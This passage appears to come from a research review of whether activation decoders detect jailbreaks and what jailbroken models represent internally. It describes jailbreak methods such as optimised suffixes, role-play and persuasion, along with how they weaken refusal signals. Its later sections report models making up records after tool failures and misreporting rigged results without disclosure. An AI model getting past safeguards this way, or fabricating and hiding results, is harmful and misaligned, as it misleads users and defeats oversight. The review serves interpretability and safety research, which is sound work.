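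But fine-tuning may make a decoder less likely to refuse. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested an Activation Oracle on facts that the Chinese model Qwen, its subject model, censors. The oracle answered more readily when it received no activations, which suggested that training it as an oracle had partly jailbroken it. If the same happened to the Predictive Concept Decoder, some of its lead over Llama could come from refusing less often to name a crime rather than from having more information about what Llama was doing.

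As a simple control to separate the two explanations, researchers could give the fine-tuned decoder the jailbreak prompt as ordinary text, with no activations, and ask it the same question. If it names the action as often as it does with activations, then the fine-tuning explains its lead, rather than the activations.

The choice of wording may also bias the results. Both the decoders and the self-reports were sensitive to how the question was phrased, so Huang and colleagues reported the best of the three wordings for each method and jailbreak. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average. As a rough calculation, suppose all three wordings have a true rate of 25%, and the five answers about any one action always agree, so each disguise provides only 50 independent observations. The standard error of each score is then about 6 points, and the best of three will be about 5 points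 too high on average.

This selection affects every method, though, so it favours the decoder only if the decoder's score depends more on the wording than the model's self-report score does. It can't by itself explain a lead of more than 20 points. On the dream framing, self-report even had more chances than the decoder, since it had four versions, but none of them reached 30% with any of the three wordings.

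The number of actions matters more. Under the same pessimistic assumption about repeated answers, a gap between 50% and 30% on 50 actions is about two standard errors. The gap would be more standard errors wide if the five answers vary or if both methods tend to get the same actions right. The dream framing also had the clearest lead of the three framings, so a repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller gap.

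These problems all weaken the claim that decoders do better than self-report. The sentence limit and the decoder's greater tendency to answer matter most, because either could produce a gap even if the model and the decoder had access to the same information.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a decoder reading Llama's activations after a dream-style jailbreak left out the harmful action less often than Llama did. Llama usually left it out when it had to sum up its thoughts in one sentence.

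### Naming the action is not predicting the response

Other features of the design don't change the comparison with self-report, but they limit the conclusions it supports. The main one is that the prompt contained the answer. The dream and distractor framings state the action in plain words. The word game splits it into pieces that the decoder has to reassemble, but a careful reader of the prompt could do the same.

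The decoder also received activations from the tokens that spell out the action, so it could have recovered the user's text from them. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to limit this text inversion in their training. When their decoder answered "How to print fake money", it may have been describing what Llama was about to do or only repeating what the user had typed.

Decoders seem prone to repeating words from the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* asked oracles why a reasoning model had abandoned a line of thought. The oracles did fairly well, but results on edited text suggested that their correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activation's position.

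The obvious check would be to have a stronger language model predict the action from the prompt alone. GPT-5-mini, already a judge in the experiment, could have done this, and it would probably have named the action almost every time because it could read the prompt directly. The closest comparison in the experiment is the third-person self-report with the response removed, in which Llama reads the conversation as an outsider and sees no more of it than the decoder does. But Llama is a weak reader here because the jailbreak text can still distract it from the question. A decoder might beat it simply because a jailbreak distracts a reader less when it arrives as activations instead of words.

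The second limit is that every prompt in the test had produced a successful jailbreak. The awareness score is therefore an estimate of one quantity:

P(decoder names the action | the jailbreak succeeded)

To use the decoder's answer as a prediction, someone would also need to know how often it names the action when the model refuses. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that the decoder names the action in 50% of those. If it also names the action in 50% of the attempts that fail, its answer carries no information about compliance, and the chance of success after hearing it is still one half. If it names the action in only 10% of the failures, the chance rises to

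0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The experiment is compatible with either case.

Huang and colleagues already had the material for part of this check. Elsewhere in the paper, they give Llama the same kind of harmful requests without any disguise, Llama refuses them all, and they ask the decoder why. They could have asked their jailbreak question about those activations too. If the decoder names the bomb as often when Llama is about to refuse as when it is about to comply, then naming the bomb doesn't predict compliance.

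The experiment also included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a decoder as a monitor. The decoder might name a crime when the user has asked about a crime novel, or when a prompt merely has the style of a jailbreak. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that the decoders "can detect jailbreaks", and they keep the phrase in the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference. But detecting jailbreaks requires telling them apart from prompts that aren't jailbreaks, which the experiment didn't test.

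The way Huang and colleagues selected successful prompts creates a less obvious problem, because Llama's response to a prompt varies from run to run. If Llama complies with a prompt only 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

So a prompt that Llama refuses four times out of five would usually stay in the test as a successful jailbreak. The prompt's activations are the same on every run, because random sampling begins only with the response, so they can't show whether a particular response will comply. At best, a decoder could estimate how likely the model is to comply, and for some of these prompts the correct prediction may have been a refusal.

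The results also come from one small model and three attack templates. Other models may recognise their own jailbroken responses more often, and other attacks may affect the activations differently.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would ask the decoder to predict how often the model complies, on prompts where the wording alone doesn't give the answer away. It could run as follows:

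1. Take each harmful action and put it into many disguises, including ones that usually fail. Add the undisguised request, the same disguises around harmless actions, and harmless prompts that mention the harmful action.
2. Sample perhaps 20 responses to each prompt and record the share that comply, using a judge that checks whether the response contains real instructions.
3. Give the decoder activations only from after the last mention of the action, and ask whether the assistant will provide the instructions. Choose the wording on a separate set of prompts and then keep it fixed.
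4. Compare its predictions with the measured rates, on actions and types of disguise that nobody used to train or tune any of the methods.

The key comparison is between prompts that name the same action, some of which Llama mostly answers and others it mostly refuses. A decoder that only repeats the request would make the same prediction for both groups.

The decoder should be compared with four baselines. The first is Llama, asked directly what it would do with the same prompt and given room to explain. The second is a stronger language model that reads the prompt as text and predicts Llama's behaviour after seeing examples of what Llama did with other prompts. The third is the fine-tuned decoder given text instead of activations, which would show what the fine-tuning contributes on its own. The fourth is a linear probe trained to predict compliance from the same activations. If the probe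 did as well as the decoder, the activations would contain the information, but predicting compliance wouldn't require a decoder.

That last outcome is quite likely. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles trained on narrow tasks could usually match linear probes but never significantly beat them. It also recommends tests that a good oracle should be able to solve but that are hard for a monitor that reads only text. On one task, about a reasoning model that backtracks, the oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match a text-only reader, and beat it with 50. Restricting a decoder to the last few tokens of a jailbreak prompt would make copying the request harder, but might also remove information the decoder legitimately needs.

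Researchers have already tried several parts of this design separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studied models that deny their hidden goals. It asked an Activation Oracle whether the assistant had responded truthfully and forced it to choose between one letter for "yes" and another for "no". A jailbreak test could use the same format to ask whether the assistant will comply. The decoder would have less room to refuse or to follow the jailbreak, and researchers wouldn't need a second model to interpret its answers.

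Harmless controls are also easy to add, but the test needs jailbreaks that fail as well. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) used 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones to test a method based on a model's internal representations. The two kinds of prompt became separable in the early layers, which the paper takes as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent almost at once. But early layers closely reflect the prompt's wording, and jailbreaks of the kind it used, such as instructions to adopt a persona, have a recognisable style. A classifier could therefore separate the prompts by style without learning anything about what the model will do.

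*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) comes closer to predicting the response. It asked models questions that they normally refuse, used two kinds of jailbreak to get answers, and trained linear probes to predict those answers from hidden states. The probes were often highly predictive, even when the hidden states came from unrelated inputs. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the probes couldn't succeed by repeating the request. However, they only predict what a jailbroken model answers and don't predict whether a given attack will get it to answer.

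*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) offers a useful example of how to compare activations with text, though it did not study jailbreaks. It predicted features of the next event in a story, either from a language model's activations or from the text so far. It scored the predictors by average precision, which is higher when a predictor ranks true cases above false ones and has a maximum of 1. Activations beat the better of the two main text predictors for all four models, by 0.041 to 0.090. A third text predictor, which used only the recent context, did better than those two for three of the models but still scored below the activations.

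The paper cautions that its result doesn't prove the text lacks the same information, since a different text predictor might extract more of it. Likewise, if the decoder beat one text-only reader on jailbreaks, a stronger reader might still match it. But if it beat a range of strong readers on prompts that name the same action, it would be hard to argue that the decoder was only repeating the prompt.

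As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment or a replication of the original one. The post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents the thinking behind Predictive Concept Decoders. In the discussion under it, its author wrote that the team was building a set of tasks for evaluating such decoders and asked for suggestions. Failed jailbreaks would be a good addition, starting with the attempts that Huang and colleagues discarded.

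## What remains readable inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

A decoder can recover only information that the activations contain, so its usefulness on a jailbroken model depends on how the jailbreak changed them. Researchers have proposed two accounts of this change. In the first, the model still represents the request as harmful, and the jailbreak only weakens the signal that triggers a refusal. In the second, the jailbreak makes the model represent the request as less harmful.

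Each account seems to be right about some jailbreaks. Persuasive rewording often weakens the representation of harm itself, while nonsense strings added to a request mostly leave it in place. Researchers have also read activations at different tokens, which explains part of their disagreement.

### A direction for harm

Most of this work uses a difference-in-means direction. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, saves the activation at the same layer and token position each time, averages each set, and subtracts:

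v(l) = μ_harmful(l) − μ_harmless(l)

Here μ is the average activation at layer *l*. Suppose two harmful requests produce activations of (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, −1).

A new activation *h* can then be compared with either the direction or the two averages. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use the averages:

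score = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For h = (4, 2), the score is about 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, which is positive, so this activation is closer to the harmful average.

Like a probe, the direction can reflect anything that differs between the two sets. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

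### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmless requests that Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B refused, and harmful requests that they accepted. Llama3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", a harmless question about investing.

The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. A chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens between these two positions to mark the end of the user's turn. These tokens add no information about the request, but they affect refusal. Removing them lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% for Llama2, from 98% to 81% for Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% for Llama3.

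At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by harm. Harmful requests that the model accepted were, on average, closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

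To test whether the directions also have different effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", so judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests, the model began to answer "Certainly", whereas it mostly kept answering "No" when they added the refusal direction.

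This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction has no effect on the model's judgement. Models also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction could push towards "No" directly and hide a change in judgement that would have produced "Certainly". The two interventions also weren't fully matched, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but had to add the refusal direction to every token for it to have much effect.

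### Which jailbreaks leave the harm readable

Zhao and colleagues then applied these measures to three kinds of jailbreak. The first adds a suffix of near-meaningless tokens that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply. The second puts the request inside a role-play template. The third rewrites the request persuasively, for example as an educational exercise.

Jailbreak suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

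To measure how often the harm remained readable, the researchers turned the score into a detector. They computed the two averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and flagged a prompt if its harmfulness score, averaged over all layers, was positive. The table gives the percentage flagged among harmful prompts that each model had accepted:

| Kind of prompt | Llama2 7B | Llama3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
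|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Role-play template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| No disguise | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

Random guessing would flag 50%, so the first account fits suffixes well on all three models and templates on two of them. But on Llama2, more than half of the successful persuasion prompts looked harmless inside the model. The last row also fits the first account poorly, because Llama3 and Qwen2 accepted many undisguised harmful requests that scored as harmless. The simplest explanation for these requests is that the model didn't represent the harm clearly, which doesn't require its refusal signal to have failed.

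Some of the gap between templates and persuasion may come from the reading position. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues publish, the last token comes right after the plain harmful request in the template, while the persuasion prompt ends with assurances that the discussion is educational. Position can't explain the suffix results, though, because the last token there follows a string of near-nonsense.

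The detector was less reliable on other data. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, the Llama3 and Qwen2 versions flagged only about a third of the unsafe prompts. The Llama2 version flagged 73%, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute these errors to the narrow range of examples used to compute the averages.

Another of their results supports that explanation. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. "Harmful" may therefore not be a single property that a probe or decoder can learn from one set of examples. When the researchers added a small number of examples of the kind of harm being tested, the Qwen2 detector's hit rate on a moderation dataset rose from 20–51%,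 depending on the category, to 83–95%.

The harmfulness of a request also seems to remain readable after a model is trained to comply with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

### Evidence that jailbreaks lower the harm itself

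The second, older account comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). They combined 25 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and tested them on four chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one while keeping most of its words. They then computed a difference-in-means direction at the tag that marks the end of the user's instruction, using a middle layer (layer 16 in the 7B models and layer 20 in the larger ones).

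For successful jailbreaks, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at each token. In an example without a jailbreak, the similarity rose quickly towards the end of the request. With a jailbreak, it was much lower at that point. This difference was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

Jailbreaks that lowered the model's representation of harm more did not succeed more often. The largest drops tended to come from two kinds of prompt that hide the harmful request among harmless writing tasks. One, which asks for several poems, worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play in which the model is the user's "evil confidant" worked 97% of the time with a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the representation of harm may not be the only way to jailbreak a model. They also cite work by Zou and colleagues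 in which Vicuna's activations still separated harmful from harmless instructions under two effective jailbreaks.

Cosine similarity may also exaggerate the drop, because it falls when an activation gains content unrelated to harm. Suppose a plain harmful request gives the activation (4, 0), where the first number measures harm. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction is 1. If a poetry task adds 3 to the second number, the activation becomes (4, 3) and the similarity falls to 0.8, although the harm value is still 4. This effect should be largest for prompts that mix several writing tasks.

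A newer study, *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), found similar results with a wider range of methods. It tested seven kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. To separate harmful requests from harmless ones, it trained three types of probe at every layer on the last token of the prompt: a linear probe, one that compares distances to the average of each class, and one that uses the main axis of variation. The training data came from 200 harmful requests and harmless versions that GPT-4 wrote, such as "how to protect personal information" for "how to steal personal information". In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on held-out requests approached 99% from around layer 10.

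The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. In later layers, the results for Llama 2 7B depended on the kind of jailbreak. The probes classified DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional stories, as safe throughout. They did the same for ReNeLLM, which can present the request as a table to complete, and CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and asks for code. By the final layers, they classified PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and AutoDAN, which evolves role-play prompts, as harmful.

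The early-layer results are weak evidence because the probes hadn't reached their full accuracy in those layers. The probes' training data also contained only plain requests and harmless rewrites of them, so it included nothing like a nested story or an encrypted program. The later-layer results are more informative, but the gap in the training data affects them too.

### Refusal signals under a jailbreak

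He and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parallel units in a model's attention step. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 did the most to promote refusal words such as "Sorry", and one in layer 26 did the most to promote affirmative words such as "Sure". The table shows how active each head was during a jailbreak. A value of 1 means the head was as active as it normally is on harmful requests, for the refusal head, or on harmless requests, for the affirmation head.

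| Jailbreak | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated role-play templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |

He et al.'s figures for Llama 2 7B show that the GCG and PAIR jailbreaks left the refusal head at full strength, so they seem to have worked by adding a competing push towards "Sure". These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the affirmative one.

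The refusal signal remains readable in this case, so neither account describes it well. The researchers saw the same thing when they multiplied the activations of one GCG prompt by the model's output matrix, which shows the words each layer favours. "Sorry" and "Sure" were both among the top five words, with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers.

Across the five models, jailbreaks that scored as safer on the probe also shifted the two heads further towards their state on harmless prompts, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. But part of this correlation comes from the method, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words they measured the heads with.

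### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts conflict as claims about all jailbreaks, but many of the results are compatible because the studies used activations from different tokens. Ball and colleagues used the tag after the instruction, and He and colleagues used the last token of the prompt. Both positions are at or near the one where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. A "harmfulness" direction taken from these positions may therefore be a refusal direction.

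*JailbreakScope* supports this reading. For two of the three types of probe, the safe end of the probe's direction corresponded to words such as "Sure", and the harmful end to "cannot" and "Sorry". When such a probe classifies a successful jailbreak as safe, it may be detecting only that the model is about to comply.

Work from the same period had linked activations at the tag to refusal, so Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the request. They reached similar conclusions, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. Some of the original drop therefore probably reflected a weaker refusal signal, but the rest might reflect a weaker harmfulness signal.

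The second account has better support in the case of persuasion, because Zhao and colleagues found the low harmfulness scores at the end of the request, where harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed how Llama 2 13B represented the user, then used Patchscopes to have the model describe its own representation of a dangerous question. The description became more charitable for some kinds of user, so context can change how a model interprets a request as well as whether it refuses.

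Their other finding fits the first account better. They passed the activation from an earlier layer straight to the output, skipping the layers in between. With all its layers, Llama 2 answered 39% of a set of subtly worded harmful requests. Using the best single early layer produced answers to 40%, but different layers produced answers to different requests, and 55% of the requests got an answer from at least one layer after the 13th. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and leaves harmful content in the earlier ones. The increase from 39% to 55% is less impressive than it looks, because each request got 13 attempts and any sign of willingness counted as an answer.

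### Predicting whether a jailbreak will work

None of these results shows that activations can predict compliance before the model responds. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can do this. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts, along with the original requests, on five open models. An automated judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and unlike the Transluce experiment, the study kept the attempts that failed.

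The researchers trained probes to predict success from the last token of the prompt, using equal numbers of successes and failures. They averaged the activation over all layers and tried a linear probe and two kinds of small neural network. In one test, the probes had seen every jailbreak method during training. In the other, the researchers held out one of the ten most successful methods at a time. The ranges cover the three types of probe:

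| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on unseen methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

So activations from the prompt can predict success for familiar methods, and a linear probe does this about as well as a more complex one. But a probe could do well just by recognising the method. Suppose half the prompts use a method that works 90% of the time, and the other half use one that works 10% of the time. A probe that identifies only the method will be right 90% of the time, without any information about how the model processes a particular request. Real methods also vary widely in success rate. On Ministral, the best one succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the median was 26%.

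The probes' results on unseen methods are worse than they first appear. Each held-out test seems to include all 300 attempts with that method, so successes and failures are not balanced. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method worked more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, compared with 55–64% for the probes.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but they accept that their probes may have missed a shared feature. The same drop in accuracy would occur if the probes had mostly learned the style of each jailbreak method. Measuring accuracy within a single method, where the style stays the same, would help separate these explanations.

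Ball and colleagues had found signs that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each kind of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between a model's activations for a request with the jailbreak and without it. Subtracting this vector from the activations during other successful jailbreaks cut their average success rate from 100% to below 14% in every case, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. The two findings may be compatible. Jailbreaks that begin with very different activations could all end up making the model less likely to refuse, and subtracting any of the vectors might reverse that effect. In that case, a probe trained on prompts could still fail to recognise a new jailbreak.

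Even an accurate decoder, if applied only to the prompt, might predict an opening refusal and miss the harmful answer that follows. Some jailbroken models in He and colleagues' experiments began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strong for the first few tokens and then faded.

### What each account predicts for a decoder

If a jailbreak weakens only the refusal signal, a decoder that reads the user's request should report that the model represents it as harmful, whether the model is about to comply or refuse. To predict compliance, the decoder must also read the tokens after the request, where the refusal signal normally appears. If it found harmfulness at the end of the request but no sign of refusal at the end of the template, that would be good evidence of this kind of jailbreak. This test would miss GCG prompts that leave the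 refusal signal strong.

If a jailbreak weakens the model's representation of harm, an accurate decoder should describe an ordinary request. That description would be correct about the model, but it wouldn't warn someone using the decoder to detect jailbreaks. A separate model that reads the text doesn't always catch them either. Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe, flagged between 0% and 18% of the persuasion prompts that had fooled Zhao and colleagues' three models, while the harmfulness score flagged between 42% and 75%. A stronger model reading the same text might do better.

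The Transluce decoder's success at naming requested actions is compatible with both accounts, because a model can represent printing money without representing it as harmful, just as it can represent a murder in a novel. To tell the accounts apart, researchers could ask a decoder separately what the user wants, whether the model treats the request as harmful, and whether it will refuse. They could ask these questions using activations from the end of the request, and then again using activations from the end of the template.

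## Do decoders reveal what a model hides, misstates or invents?

What a model says can differ from what it computes, even without a jailbreak. It may follow an instruction not to mention a hint, give a false account of how it reached an answer, or make up a record when a tool fails. In several tests of these behaviors, decoders reported what the model had left out. The results are most convincing when the text contained no evidence of the omitted fact, as with a secret word the model had learned in training. In the tests with hints and invented records, someone reading the transcript carefully could often have found the same information.

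### A hint the model was told to hide

Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each prime number from the 9,950th to the 9,999th and checked that it didn't know the answers. Then they put the answer in the user's message as a hint, called it a "top-secret shortcut", and checked that Llama now answered correctly. Llama got these questions right only with the hint, so it must have used the hint.

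The researchers gave the decoders the activations for the user's message and asked whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. They asked Llama a similar question by continuing the conversation. They took ten answers per prime from each method, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer described a hint or claimed a legitimate method, such as a calculation or a lookup table.

Llama tended to make up a clever method, and in one answer it credited "a clever combination of algorithms and mathematical insights". The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. The Predictive Concept Decoder with its bottleneck removed did best, followed closely by LatentQA. With the usual 16 concepts per token, the Predictive Concept Decoder began to report the hint only after about 72 million tokens of pretraining.

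But the user also told Llama not to mention the hint and to pretend it had worked out the answer itself. Llama was following that instruction when it gave its false account, so the test doesn't show that it couldn't report the hint. The comparison would be fairer if Llama were first told to disregard the instruction.

The decoders' answers also stayed close to the wording of the message. One sample from the Predictive Concept Decoder repeated the phrase "top-secret shortcut" and described the assistant as pretending to figure out the answer. A LatentQA sample described the question as containing the answer and quoted a number. A decoder that only reconstructed the user's message would do just as well.

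Because Llama used the hint every time, the test can't distinguish a decoder that detects the presence of a hint from one that detects whether Llama used it. Researchers could ask for the fifth prime instead, with the same kind of secret hint saying that it is 11. If Llama also answers 11 when the hint gives a wrong number, it isn't relying on the hint. A decoder that tracks Llama's computation should then give a different output from the one it gave for the 9,950th prime.

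### Concepts that appear nowhere in the text

Huang and colleagues' other test rules out copying from the prompt. They took 58 concepts, such as trumpets and volcanoes, and had GPT-5-mini write two short passages for each, one hinting at the concept and one about something else. For "dog", one passage might describe someone with floppy ears who loves chasing toys, and the other someone with two children who loves chasing her dreams. Subtracting the activations for the unrelated passage from those for the hinting passage gives a vector for the concept.

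The researchers added this vector to Llama's activations while it processed the message "Hi." They then asked the decoders whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. They also asked Llama what it was thinking about, and added the vector at every token of its reply as well.

The Predictive Concept Decoder named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, but its answers varied in precision. When the concept was trumpets, it listed several instruments, including trumpets. For lightning, it mentioned "Aether" and "Energy", which GPT-5-mini counted as related to lightning but not as naming it. For dog, it described a virtual assistant.

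The decoder must have got "trumpets" from the activations, since nobody could guess it from "Hi." But the researchers had put the concept there, using a vector derived from a passage about it, and that passage resembles the material that decoders train on. A vector can also carry a concept without affecting what the model does.

Bazzani and Mossing screened for this when they ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They built each concept's vector from 64 pairs of passages and dropped the xylophone vector because it didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. Their standard Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) could describe the remaining concepts. As with some of the Taboo words, it did so more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, which isn't surprising because they had injected the concepts at layer 12.

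### Knowledge the model can't report

A model can also pick up something from a text without being able to report it. Knowing roughly when a book was written helps a model predict the next word, for example, but developers probably don't train assistants to date prose. Bazzani and Mossing tested three properties of this kind, after removing documents that gave the answer away:

| Property | Documents | Possible answers | Positions read per document |
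|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a blog's author | 901 | 3 age groups | 8 |
| When a book was written | 996 | 3 periods between 1700 and 1920 | 4 |
| Native language of an essay's author | 849 | 9 languages | 5 |

Qwen3-8B guessed each property twice, once from the document and once from the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations. The researchers repeated this with 32 wordings of the question, and Qwen guessed better from the descriptions for almost every wording.

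Testing so many wordings makes it unlikely that one badly phrased question caused the result. The decoder therefore beat self-report in a fairer test than the prime-number one. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic using the documents alone, was considerably more accurate than the decoder.

Some of the NLA's advantage may also come from its warm start, which trained it to imitate summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from text. This training may have taught it to detect period or background in a way that Qwen doesn't. Qwen also received eight descriptions per position, or 32 to 64 per document. Researchers could control for both by training a copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary from text, then giving Qwen the same number of these summaries.

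### Did the hint change the answer?

To find out whether a hint misled a model, researchers need cases where it did and cases where it didn't. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions in a row. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again:

| Answer with the square | Answer without it | Label |
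|---|---|---|
| The marked wrong option | Correct | Influenced |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Not influenced |

They asked every question five times each way and kept only those where at least four answers agreed, which left 438 questions of each type, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 then read an NLA description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 other descriptions and their correct labels for comparison, and estimated how likely it was that the square had influenced Qwen.

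This test is harder than the one with prime numbers because every prompt contains a misleading square, so a decoder can't succeed by reporting that there is one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up, but they asked whether the squares marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text.

The NLAs improved at this task during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then stopped. Giving them more layers and earlier tokens, and penalising false claims, made no clear difference. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), which found that NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

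That would make sense, because a model can detect that the square marks option B and choose B without working out what it would have answered without the hint. The reading position may matter too. At the square, Qwen hasn't yet read any later options, so it may not have settled on an answer.

Longer training didn't affect every ability in the same way. On average over 12 training runs, covering four versions of the method, the NLAs got worse at dating books after round 100 but kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of training. They made no further progress on the age of blog authors. An auditor therefore can't choose one stopping point that suits every question.

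### Invented records and misreported results

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, that it couldn't complete because a tool it needed was broken. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the missing value without disclosing that it had. They then averaged Qwen's activations over a window around the invented text and sampled 48 descriptions of the average.

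Some descriptions called the invented text "mock license records" or "fake wallet audit results". Only about 1% of descriptions suggested an invention when the transcript contained none. That low rate matters because the tasks were artificial, so a decoder might have called any of their data "mock".

Widening the window improved the results until the window extended past the invented text. For secret words, widening it made the results worse, because the word showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's reply and averaging over more text diluted it. The best way to read a transcript therefore depends on how long the model keeps representing the information.

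The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare NLAs. A person reading the transcript could also see that the tool had failed and that Qwen had supplied a value anyway. The activations might add evidence of whether Qwen represented the value as false, which would help separate a lie from a mistake. Simpler methods may be enough to catch the false claim itself. Karvonen and colleagues found that an Activation Oracle could identify hallucinations from a single activation, but that simple prompting also did well.

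Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a subtler misreport by giving Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigging its calculation tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and was relying on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

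The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Claude noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because the other method confirmed where the number came from but not how Claude interpreted the conflict.

In another case, the confirmation came from the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned the language long before Claude switched to it, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

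Huang and colleagues also tried to uncover unstated reasons. Llama typically cited the user's safety when it refused 50 harmful requests. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, their decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 refusals, the description of one of the strongest concepts included legal contexts.

This is weak support for a hidden motive. The question offered self-interest as one of two options, and the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events. A concept that broad might be active on many harmless prompts too. A claim about Llama's error in ranking 9.11 above 9.9 had better support. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and earlier work had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

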